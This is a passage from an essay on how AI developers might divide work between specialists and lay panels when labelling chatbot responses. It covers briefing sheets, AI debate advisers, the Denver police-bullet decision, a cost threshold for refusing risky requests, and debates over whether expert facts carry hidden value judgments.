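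Even a careful programme can bias a jury through what it leaves out. In Queensland, the organisers invited two community groups to speak for local people, but both refused because they distrusted the process, so elected councillors did most of the speaking for the communities. On the first day, the jurors' bus ran late and turned round 10 kilometres short of the Bloomfield River, so they never visited the people who used the road. They got out in the rainforest instead, and one juror later said the visit had made him think about the area's international importance.

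Niemeyer and Blamey suspect that a visit to the communities would have strengthened the case for the road, much as the unplanned stop strengthened the case for the forest. Nobody had told the jurors anything false, and the organisers had explained why the two groups were absent, but the jurors could not tell from that what the groups would have said. The jury had only 12 members and ended up split seven to five, so one more stop on the bus route could have changed the majority.

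### A fact sheet for one medical case

The Queensland jury had four days to consider one road. A panel labeling 300 AI responses in four six-hour days would have less than five minutes for each. A briefing on each response would have to be readable in about a minute, which limits it to perhaps 150 words.

Some evidence suggests that a short text can inform people who have not taken part in any hearings. University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* describes a 2026 field experiment in which people who read a citizens' jury's statement on forest policy knew more about the subject afterward. The experiment does not show that they would judge a difficult case better.

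Suppose that a doctor asks a chatbot whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, and the chatbot recommends a hold. The sheet might look like this, with figures invented for the example:

| Part of the sheet | Text |
|---|---|
| The patient | Last night she told a friend that she wanted to die. Today she says the feeling has passed. She wants to go home, and her sister has offered to stay with her. |
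| The AI's recommendation | Keep her in hospital against her wishes. |
| What a hold involves | The hospital can keep her for up to three days. After that it needs a court's permission. |
| If she goes home | Of 1,000 similar patients, about 10 seriously harm themselves within a month, and 990 do not. |
| If the hospital holds her | Of 1,000 similar patients, about 6 seriously harm themselves within a month, and 994 do not. Some of the 1,000 avoid asking for help in future. |
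| What specialists dispute | Whether the hold causes the difference, since doctors do not choose at random whom to hold. |

A rater who thought that a hold lasts for months would learn from this sheet that it lasts three days. She would also learn that holds might prevent serious harm to roughly four patients in 1,000. She would still have to decide whether that benefit justifies taking away the patient's liberty for three days.

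Suppose the writer adds one more sentence: "Sending her home would leave her unprotected at a dangerous time." It reads like a summary of the facts, but "unprotected" leaves out the sister, and "dangerous" implies that a risk of 10 in 1,000 is too high, which the rater was supposed to judge. A writer who opposed the hold could do the same by adding that it would "needlessly detain" 996 of every 1,000 patients. The number follows from the sheet, but "needlessly" is the writer's judgment.

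Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If the writer deleted the sentence about patients who avoid asking for help in future, the sheet would favour the hold, but a reviewer checking it line by line would find no errors. It would be better to have two specialists who disagree about the verdict each add any facts the other left out, provided both accept them as true.

A developer could also test the wording by showing the sheet to 40 people and asking which verdict its writer seems to prefer. If they guessed at random, 28 or more would give the same answer only about 2% of the time. Someone should reread the sheet if 28 or more agree, though it may not be slanted, because the facts themselves may favour one side.

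The Finnish results suggest two further checks. Raters could answer a quick question about each sheet, such as how long a hold can last, so that the developer can set aside labels from people who missed a relevant fact. Panel members could also write a joint explanation of their verdict for a sample of cases, since doing so for all 300 would be too slow. If they did not know in advance which cases would be sampled, they would have a reason to read every sheet closely enough to defend their verdict.

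### What an AI adviser could add

Specialists would need a long time to write and check 300 sheets. An AI system could draft them in minutes and also answer panel members' questions.

AI systems can already mediate between members of a group fairly well, but advising a panel is a different task. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that reads each person's opinion and drafts a statement that the whole group might accept. In an earlier experiment, participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. But those results measure agreement, and a group can agree on a false statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could also help people find trustworthy information, which is closer to what a labelling panel needs.

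AI can help untrained people answer specialist questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave one group of novices access to several AI models and limited another to internet search. Across eight sets of biology tasks, the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the others (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

That is a large effect, but the ratio alone doesn't show how accurate the novices became. It could reflect a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. The novices also had to find an answer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, whereas a panel member labelling a response has a few minutes to decide whether a supplied answer is right. Advice could help with both, but a panel member who adopts the adviser's verdict adds nothing to it.

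### One adviser or two opposed ones

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested what happens when people without the relevant facts listen to AI advisers that have them. Human judges answered questions about stories they could not read, choosing between one right and one wrong answer. Some judges heard a single adviser, assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. Others heard two advisers argue for opposite answers. The advisers could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text.

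Judges were right 60% of the time with no adviser, 78% with one adviser, and 88% with two opposed advisers, where guessing would give 50%. Making the opposed advisers more persuasive also made non-expert judges more accurate. This is encouraging, because training that makes a lone model more persuasive can make its wrong answers harder to spot. With two opposed advisers, the extra skill seems to help the one defending the correct answer more.

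In similar experiments, opposing arguments have not always helped judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short opposing arguments by human writers to help them answer difficult reading questions, but the arguments did not improve their accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models as the judges. They were more accurate with debate than without help when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other kinds of task. A lay panel judging medical advice also lacks information that the adviser has, but no single text behind the advice would settle every dispute, so checkable quotations may be harder to find.

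*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to the cases that developers worry about, because its human judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong views. They were about ten percentage points more accurate with two opposed AI advisers than with one adviser arguing for one side. The improvement was about 15 points among people with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and about five among sceptics, whose prior beliefs made them resist the right answer. Researchers could mark these claims as true or false, so we can infer little from the result about how a debate would affect a panel's view of an involuntary hold.

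### When the adviser makes the same mistakes

If an AI adviser learned from the same sources as the model whose answers the panel is judging, or is the same model, it may share that model's errors. It may then confidently approve a wrong answer, and the panel will be more certain of it than before. Ten specialists would write briefing sheets with different slants, but one AI system might slant all 300 in the same direction, and adding more panel members would not correct this.

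The usual remedy is to use opposed advisers, so that one of them has to argue against the answer even if a model would not have questioned it unprompted. To see how much this might help, suppose a single adviser is right about 95% of the answers, and panel members accept 94% of its correct verdicts and reject 62% of its wrong ones. These last two rates are invented, but they average to the 78% accuracy that Khan and colleagues found when the adviser was wrong half the time. Suppose also that a panel with opposed advisers is right 88% of the time on every kind of case.

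| Panel's mistakes in 1,000 cases | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| The 950 cases that the single adviser gets right | 57 | 114 |
| The 50 cases that it gets wrong | 19 | 6 |
| All cases | 76 | 120 |

The panel makes fewer mistakes in total with a single adviser, because the adviser is usually right and the panel usually believes it. Opposed advisers help in the 50 cases where the single adviser is wrong, but they also cast doubt on many sound answers. A developer might reasonably use one adviser for everyday questions and two when a wrong label could lead to serious harm.

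However, the figure of six is probably too low. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, both advisers had read the story, so the one defending the right answer could look for evidence in it. In the 50 cases in the table, by contrast, the model itself is mistaken. If it learned a drug dose that doctors have since abandoned, an adviser built on the same model may have no good argument for the new one, and the debate would make the old dose look well tested. Opposed advisers can expose an error that a model recognises once it has to look for one, but they are much less likely to expose a false belief they share.

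Developers can reduce this problem by using advisers from different companies and letting them search current medical guidelines, with software to check their quotations as in the story experiment. Different companies' models may still have learned the same mistake from the same websites, so the developer needs to measure how often this happens. It could mix answers with errors that specialists have already confirmed into the panel's questions, including errors the advisers themselves make when asked the same question. Some panel members could judge these answers alone, others with a specialist's fact sheet, and others with one or two AI advisers. If the groups with AI advisers accepted more of the shared errors than the group that judged alone, the advice would be making those labels worse, even if it raised the panel's overall accuracy.

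## Can the facts be left to experts and the values to the public?

Giving a panel a fact sheet and leaving the verdict to its members works only if specialists can state the facts without also deciding how much each outcome matters. The classic argument for dividing the work this way is *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), which the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman wrote after helping Denver choose bullets for its police.

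### Bullets for the Denver police

In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets, arguing that they did too little to stop a person from firing back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that it caused far worse injuries. The city held hearings, and both sides brought in ballistics experts, as Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

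Hammond and Adelman thought the two sides were arguing about the wrong thing. Because everyone argued for or against particular bullets, policymakers ended up making claims about ballistics, and ballistics experts ended up recommending policy. LESL's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* describes how the US government was already paying an Army laboratory to compare cartridges by, among other things, their potential to incapacitate people. Such tests alone could not have settled the dispute, because they can show a council which bullet is most likely to stop a gunman, but not how much an officer's safety matters compared with a bystander's.

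Hammond and Adelman therefore asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, leaving aside which bullet to buy. Three things mattered to them: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not fire back), the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each of the three, and a formula combined their ratings with weights for how much each feature mattered:

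$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3.$$

Here each $x$ is an expert rating, on a common scale where higher is better, and each $w$ is a weight. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the old one and was less likely to injure people seriously or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's choice. The city council and the other parties accepted this bullet.

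The experts' ratings had removed much of the conflict. Both sides had assumed that a bullet that stops people better must also injure them more. But injury depends mainly on how far a bullet penetrates, and stopping effectiveness on how wide a wound it makes, so some bullets did well on both. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet. Any sensible weighting of stopping effectiveness and injury would have picked one of those eight, so the policymakers' disagreement about values affected only the choice among them.

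Equal weights were less neutral than they sound. The experts' ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly related, so the formula nearly counted the same thing twice. Suppose one bullet scores 9 out of 10 on stopping effectiveness and 4 on each of the two safety features, and another scores 5 and 7. With three equal weights, the second bullet wins by 6.3 to 5.7. If the council had treated safety as a single feature, the first would have won by 6.5 to 6. Choosing which features to list is therefore a value judgment too.

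The Denver case is also weaker evidence for public weights than it first appears, because the weights did not come from the public. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) reports that Adelman later concluded that, in general, policymakers should make the value judgments and technical experts the factual ones. If an AI developer adopted this approach, a lay panel would take the policymakers' place.

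### Finding out what people's weights are

Few people could say offhand how much more they care about one thing than another, so Hammond usually had a person judge many cases and then fitted an equation to the judgments. In a study he published in 1955, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from an inkblot test. Equations fitted to each clinician's judgments of half the patients predicted that clinician's judgments of the other half, with a typical correlation of 0.85. A developer could show panel members 50 invented requests that differ in the chance of misuse, the possible harm and the value of the research, then work out from the verdicts how much weight each member gives each factor.

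The method can also separate disagreement about values from inconsistency. Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments by Berndt Brehmer in which pairs of people who judged cases by conflicting rules had to reach joint answers. Over many cases their rules grew more alike, but they went on disagreeing, more because they applied the new rules inconsistently than because their rules still differed. Two panel members who share values could therefore give opposite verdicts on a request, and a developer might wrongly record a moral disagreement.

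Members with different values can also agree. If every risky request in the set has little research value, a member who cares only about risk and one who cares only about research will agree on all of them. The developer should include risky requests with great research value and safe ones with little.

Another reason Dawes gives for leaving the last step to a formula is that people are good at choosing and rating the relevant features of a case but bad at combining them. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but an equation using the doctors' ratings of the features did predict survival time. This evidence comes from questions with a measurable outcome. But no later event will show whether a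 panel weighed liberty against safety correctly, so on value questions the formula's advantage is that it treats like cases alike.

### A threshold for refusals

Let $H$ be the average harm when a chatbot helps someone who intends misuse, and $B$ the loss when it refuses someone honest. If $p$ is the probability of misuse, answering costs $pH$ on average and refusing costs $(1-p)B$. Refusing is the better choice when $pH$ is larger than $(1-p)B$, which means when

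$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

Specialists estimate $p$, the probability of misuse, and the panel decides how large $H$ is compared with $B$. Suppose the panel sets $H$ at 999 times $B$, which makes the threshold 0.001. If specialists estimate $p$ at 0.0005, the expected loss is about $0.5B$ from answering and $1B$ from refusing, so the chatbot should answer. If they estimate $p$ at 0.005, the expected loss from answering rises to about $5B$ while the loss from refusing stays at about $1B$, so it should refuse.

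The verdicts change if the panel's weights do, even though the experts' estimates stay the same:

| Panel's view of the harm | Threshold | Estimate of 0.0005 | Estimate of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times the loss from a wrong refusal | 0.01 | Answer | Answer |
| 999 times | 0.001 | Answer | Refuse |
| 9,999 times | 0.0001 | Refuse | Refuse |

This matches the view of Wintermute and colleagues that human values and governance norms set the acceptable level of risk. Panel members would struggle to choose between ratios of 999 and 9,999 in the abstract, but a developer can turn the ratio into a concrete question. If 1,000 people send this request and one of them intends harm, should the chatbot refuse all 1,000? A panel that finds refusing and answering equally good has set $H$ at 999 times $B$.

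However, $H$ also depends on how much the chatbot's help raises the chance of a disaster, which is a question of fact. Most people who want to cause a disaster would fail even with that help, and some would succeed without it. Suppose a panel considers an outbreak as bad as ten million wrong refusals, and specialists think the chatbot's help would raise a malicious user's chance of causing an outbreak by 1 in 10,000. The average harm from helping that user is then 1,000 times $B$. The panel could only guess at the 1 in 10,000, so the developer should ask the panel how bad an outbreak would be and ask specialists how much the chatbot's help raises the chance of one.

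The specialists also have as much power over the verdict as the panel does. When $H$ is much larger than $B$, a tenfold change in $p$ has the same effect as a tenfold change in the panel's ratio. A specialist who quietly inflates $p$ to be safe can therefore cancel the panel's decision to be more permissive.

The formula also compares only the listed options. In Denver, the solution was a bullet that was neither the old one nor the one the chief wanted. For refusals, a developer could add the option of answering only users who verify their identity. The table below sets $H$ at 999 times $B$. It also assumes that verification is a twentieth as bad for an honest user as a refusal and that it stops nine in ten malicious users, though both of these figures are invented.

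| Average cost per request | Misuse estimate 0.0005 | Misuse estimate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | $0.50B$ | $5.00B$ |
| Refuse everyone | $1.00B$ | $1.00B$ |
| Answer verified users only | $0.10B$ | $0.55B$ |

Verification has the lowest expected loss under both estimates, so specialists whose risk estimates differ tenfold don't need to resolve their disagreement. A panel that could only choose between answering and refusing would not have discovered this.

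### How much evidence is enough?

The main objection to this division is that the experts' facts already contain value judgments. Scientists rarely have complete evidence, so they run some risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, which philosophers call inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. It makes sense to demand far more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

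The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, compares an expert who makes a public claim to a person shouting "Fire!" in a building. Shouting too readily may get people hurt in the rush to escape, but waiting for certainty may let them burn. Experts know that people will act on their claims, so Douglas thinks it would be reckless of them to ignore what happens if they are wrong.

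Suppose a biologist is writing a fact sheet on a modified virus. In the only experiment, none of 20 healthy animals caught it from infected ones. She could write that the virus "does not spread between animals" or that its spread "has not been ruled out". Even if each animal had a one in seven chance of catching it, all 20 would escape about 5% of the time. A biologist who mostly fears an outbreak will want to test more animals before writing that the virus does not spread, while one who mostly fears delaying a vaccine may be satisfied with 20. Both can be honest and careful, but a lay panel reading the sheet will see only a statement of fact, not the value judgment behind it.

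Statistical conventions do not remove the choice. Many fields accept a result only if pure chance would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. Douglas (2023) argues in *The importance of values for science* that such a rule is itself a decision about which mistakes to tolerate. Scientists who follow it still have to decide whether it suits their question.

Allan Mazur's *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981) gives a more everyday example. If someone claims that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful, people who defend the juice will find it very hard to show that it has no bad effect at all. Anyone judging the dispute has to decide which side must prove its case, and no experiment can settle that. A rater asked whether a chatbot's answer about biology is "safe" faces the same question, usually without noticing.

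### Can experts just report the odds?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can say how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let whoever has to act apply their own values. The refusal threshold works this way, since the specialist gives a number and never says whether the request is "dangerous". *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, likewise attributes much of the confusion between fact and value to the failure to handle uncertainty with explicit, analytical methods.

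Rudner anticipated this reply. He would answer that a scientist who says the probability of misuse is 0.005 is already accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. Jeffrey's defenders can respond that a probability only expresses how strongly the scientist believes something. But a specialist who writes 0.005 on a panel's fact sheet expects the panel to act on that number, so it matters what evidence she considered good enough for it.

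Douglas adds that scientists make many choices before they have any number to report, such as how to classify ambiguous observations, which odd results to discard and when to stop an experiment. Experts cannot lay out all these uncertainties for the public to examine. A developer could tell specialists to follow a fixed procedure, but whoever wrote the procedure would then have made the choices.

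Estimates of misuse are especially open to this problem. Developers rarely learn what users did with an answer, so a specialist has to guess how many of the people who send a given request mean harm. Even combining the estimates involves a choice. If three specialists estimate the probability of misuse at 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.005, their average is 0.002, and a panel with a threshold of 0.001 would refuse. If the developer uses the median, 0.0005, the panel would answer.

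The objection is sound, but it matters in practice only when the experts' hidden choices could change the verdict. A developer can check this by asking each specialist for the lowest and highest figures she could defend. If the answers run from 0.0001 to 0.0008, all are below the panel's threshold, and the specialists' caution makes no difference. If they run from 0.0005 to 0.005, that caution could decide the case, so the specialists should explain the range to the panel and let its members choose how cautious to be.

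This fits Douglas's own position fairly well. Douglas wants experts to use values only to judge how much an uncertainty matters, never as a substitute for evidence. The public can then debate both what the evidence indicates and which mistakes people are willing to risk. A range can still be slanted, but a developer could reduce this danger by collecting ranges separately from specialists with opposite leanings, such as a biosecurity officer and a vaccine researcher.

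### Who decides which questions are technical?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans separate a technical phase of a public decision from a political one, a division that does not require value-free facts. People have a say in the technical phase because they know something relevant, and in the political phase because they are citizens whom the decision affects.

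The technical phase is open to people without degrees. Collins and Evans drew on Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached their land. The farmers knew things about their pastures and flocks that government scientists had overlooked. Similarly, someone who has been through an involuntary psychiatric hold knows things about it that a physician may not, and could help write the fact sheet. A lay rater without such experience has no special claim to join the technical phase, though she has as much right as anyone to join the political one.

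In later work, Collins and Evans argued that politicians may overrule a scientific consensus but must not misrepresent it. A lay panel could follow the same rule. It might refuse all requests to make viruses more transmissible, even if specialists thought the risk very small, as long as its report accurately stated their view.

Wynne and another scholar of science and politics, Sheila Jasanoff, objected in 2003 that the division comes too late, because someone has already made a political decision about which question the technical phase should answer. Experts who calculate the probability of misuse, for example, are not asking whether a private company should control access to such knowledge.

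Air-quality planning in the Denver region in the early 1980s supports the objection. Planners set up a citizens' task force that was supposed to influence policy. But at each stage the planners eliminated options, selected information or combined it, and they treated these steps as technical. Nobody made clear to the citizens that the steps had important implications for values. Researchers who studied the process concluded that the citizens had in effect been excluded from any meaningful role. AI developers can do the same by accident. If specialists sort requests into low, medium and high risk before a panel sees them, they have already drawn lines that the panel was supposed to draw.

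Collins and Evans can still reply that a badly run technical phase doesn't justify letting people vote on how a virus spreads. The more practical lesson is to show the panel the list of questions and options before specialists begin work, and let it add to the list.

### Is anybody an expert on values?

The usual democratic argument for leaving facts to experts and values to the public is that nobody is an expert on what a public should value. Other people can test a virologist's knowledge by checking her predictions, but they have no comparable way to test whether someone is right about how much liberty is worth.

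Some philosophers think people can be experts on values too. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who reasons well, knows the facts and has time to reflect is more likely than others to reach a sound moral conclusion. This argument has some force against relying on a lay rater who spends three minutes on a case. An ethicist who has studied involuntary treatment for years will have thought of considerations most people would miss.

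But it doesn't follow that the ethicist should decide. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, because others can reasonably reject that person's claim to know better. This is a stronger basis for the democratic argument because it holds even if moral expertise exists. The ethicist can then testify before a panel, whose members can use whatever they find convincing.

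A harder problem is that the panel may not bear the consequences of its decision. Members who have never done research or waited for a treatment may think that a wrong refusal causes very little loss. If most members set the harm at 9,999 times that loss and the two who need the vaccine set it at 99 times, their thresholds differ a hundredfold. The majority's figure alone would hide the minority's, so the developer should report both. A panel of 20 is also not an electorate, so its authority depends on whether the people it represents would see it as fair.

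The public's values may also be muddled. Hammond (1980) complained that incoherent social values governed technological choices and that "technical competence abounds, but philosophical competence is absent from public policy formation". Fitting equations to people's verdicts can show them where they contradict themselves. If panel members see that they accepted one risk but rejected a smaller one for the same benefit, they can decide which verdict they meant.

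### Four ways to divide the work

A developer that wants labels on 300 AI responses could divide the work in several ways. The hours below are rough. They assume that two specialists each spend half an hour on a fact sheet, and that a specialist needs five minutes to check or score a response. They also assume that a panel member takes four minutes to reach a verdict and a lone rater three, that a panel takes 16 hours to write a rubric, and that a mixed panel discusses each response for 15 minutes.

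| Design | Specialists' hours | Lay hours | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists write fact sheets, then a panel of 20 gives verdicts | 300 | 400 | Slanted or incomplete sheets |
| A panel of 20 writes a rubric, then three specialists apply it | 75 | 320 | Specialists reinterpret vague criteria |
| Eleven lay raters score alone, then two specialists veto factual errors | 50 | 165 | Good answers that raters rejected stay rejected |
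| Eight lay people and four specialists discuss every response | 300 | 600 | Specialists dominate |

Specialists can write a fact sheet and leave the verdict to a panel of citizens. This design gives the public the most direct control over each case. It suits cases like the psychiatric hold, where the facts fit on a page and the verdict depends on how people weigh them. It is expensive because specialists must write a new sheet for every response. It fails if the sheets leave out something important, and panel members will apply their own values unevenly as they tire. Fitting an equation to each member's verdicts would show which ones are out of line with that member's others, so the panel could review those cases.

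**Lay rubric, applied by experts.** The public writes the rubric once, and each further batch of 300 responses needs only the specialists' 75 hours. CoVal's participants have already shown that lay people can write sensible criteria. As Dawes advised, specialists rate separate features and a formula adds up the ratings. The design fails when the criteria are vague. The psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot disclaimers would read "be honest about the AI's limits" in incompatible ways, so the panel should illustrate each criterion with a few cases it has already decided.

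The weights in a rubric sometimes matter little. Dawes points out that if two features are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and one that counts the second double have a correlation of 0.80, so they rank cases in much the same order. The weights matter more when the features are negatively correlated. If the correlation between the features is −0.5, the correlation between the two scores drops to 0.50. Caution and helpfulness often conflict in dual-use requests, so a panel should spend more time on their weights than on those for features such as clarity and politeness.

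An **expert veto on factual error** is the cheapest design and would catch the errors that lay readers most often miss, such as a harmful dose in a fluent answer. But a veto can only remove a bad answer that raters approved. It cannot restore a good one that they rejected. A specialist who sees that raters turned down an antivenom request cannot tell why unless the raters wrote down their reasons. Specialists may also start to veto answers that they merely dislike. Requiring them to name the false statement and cite a source against it would make this harder, though an answer can also mislead by omission, with no false statement to name.

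In a mixed panel, specialists and lay people discuss each case together. Only this design lets a lay member ask at once why a risk counts as "unacceptable", which may expose a hidden value judgment. But it takes the most time, and the lay members may defer to the specialists. Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel found in 1972 that lay judges in German criminal courts, who sit and vote with professional judges, rarely changed the verdict. A developer could have lay members vote first and in private, with the specialists answering questions but not voting. That would make the panel similar to a citizens' jury, and the developer would have to choose the specialists as carefully as it would for one.

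A combination could save much of the panel's time. The panel would set the ratio of harms and approve the list of options once, and specialists would give a range for the probability of misuse in each case. The formula would settle every case whose range lies wholly on one side of the threshold. If that left 30 of the 300 cases, a panel meeting for four six-hour days could spend 48 minutes on each instead of less than five. But if the specialists were overconfident, their ranges would be too narrow, and the formula would settle the cases that most needed the panel's judgment. A developer could guard against this by sending the panel a random sample of the cases the formula had settled.
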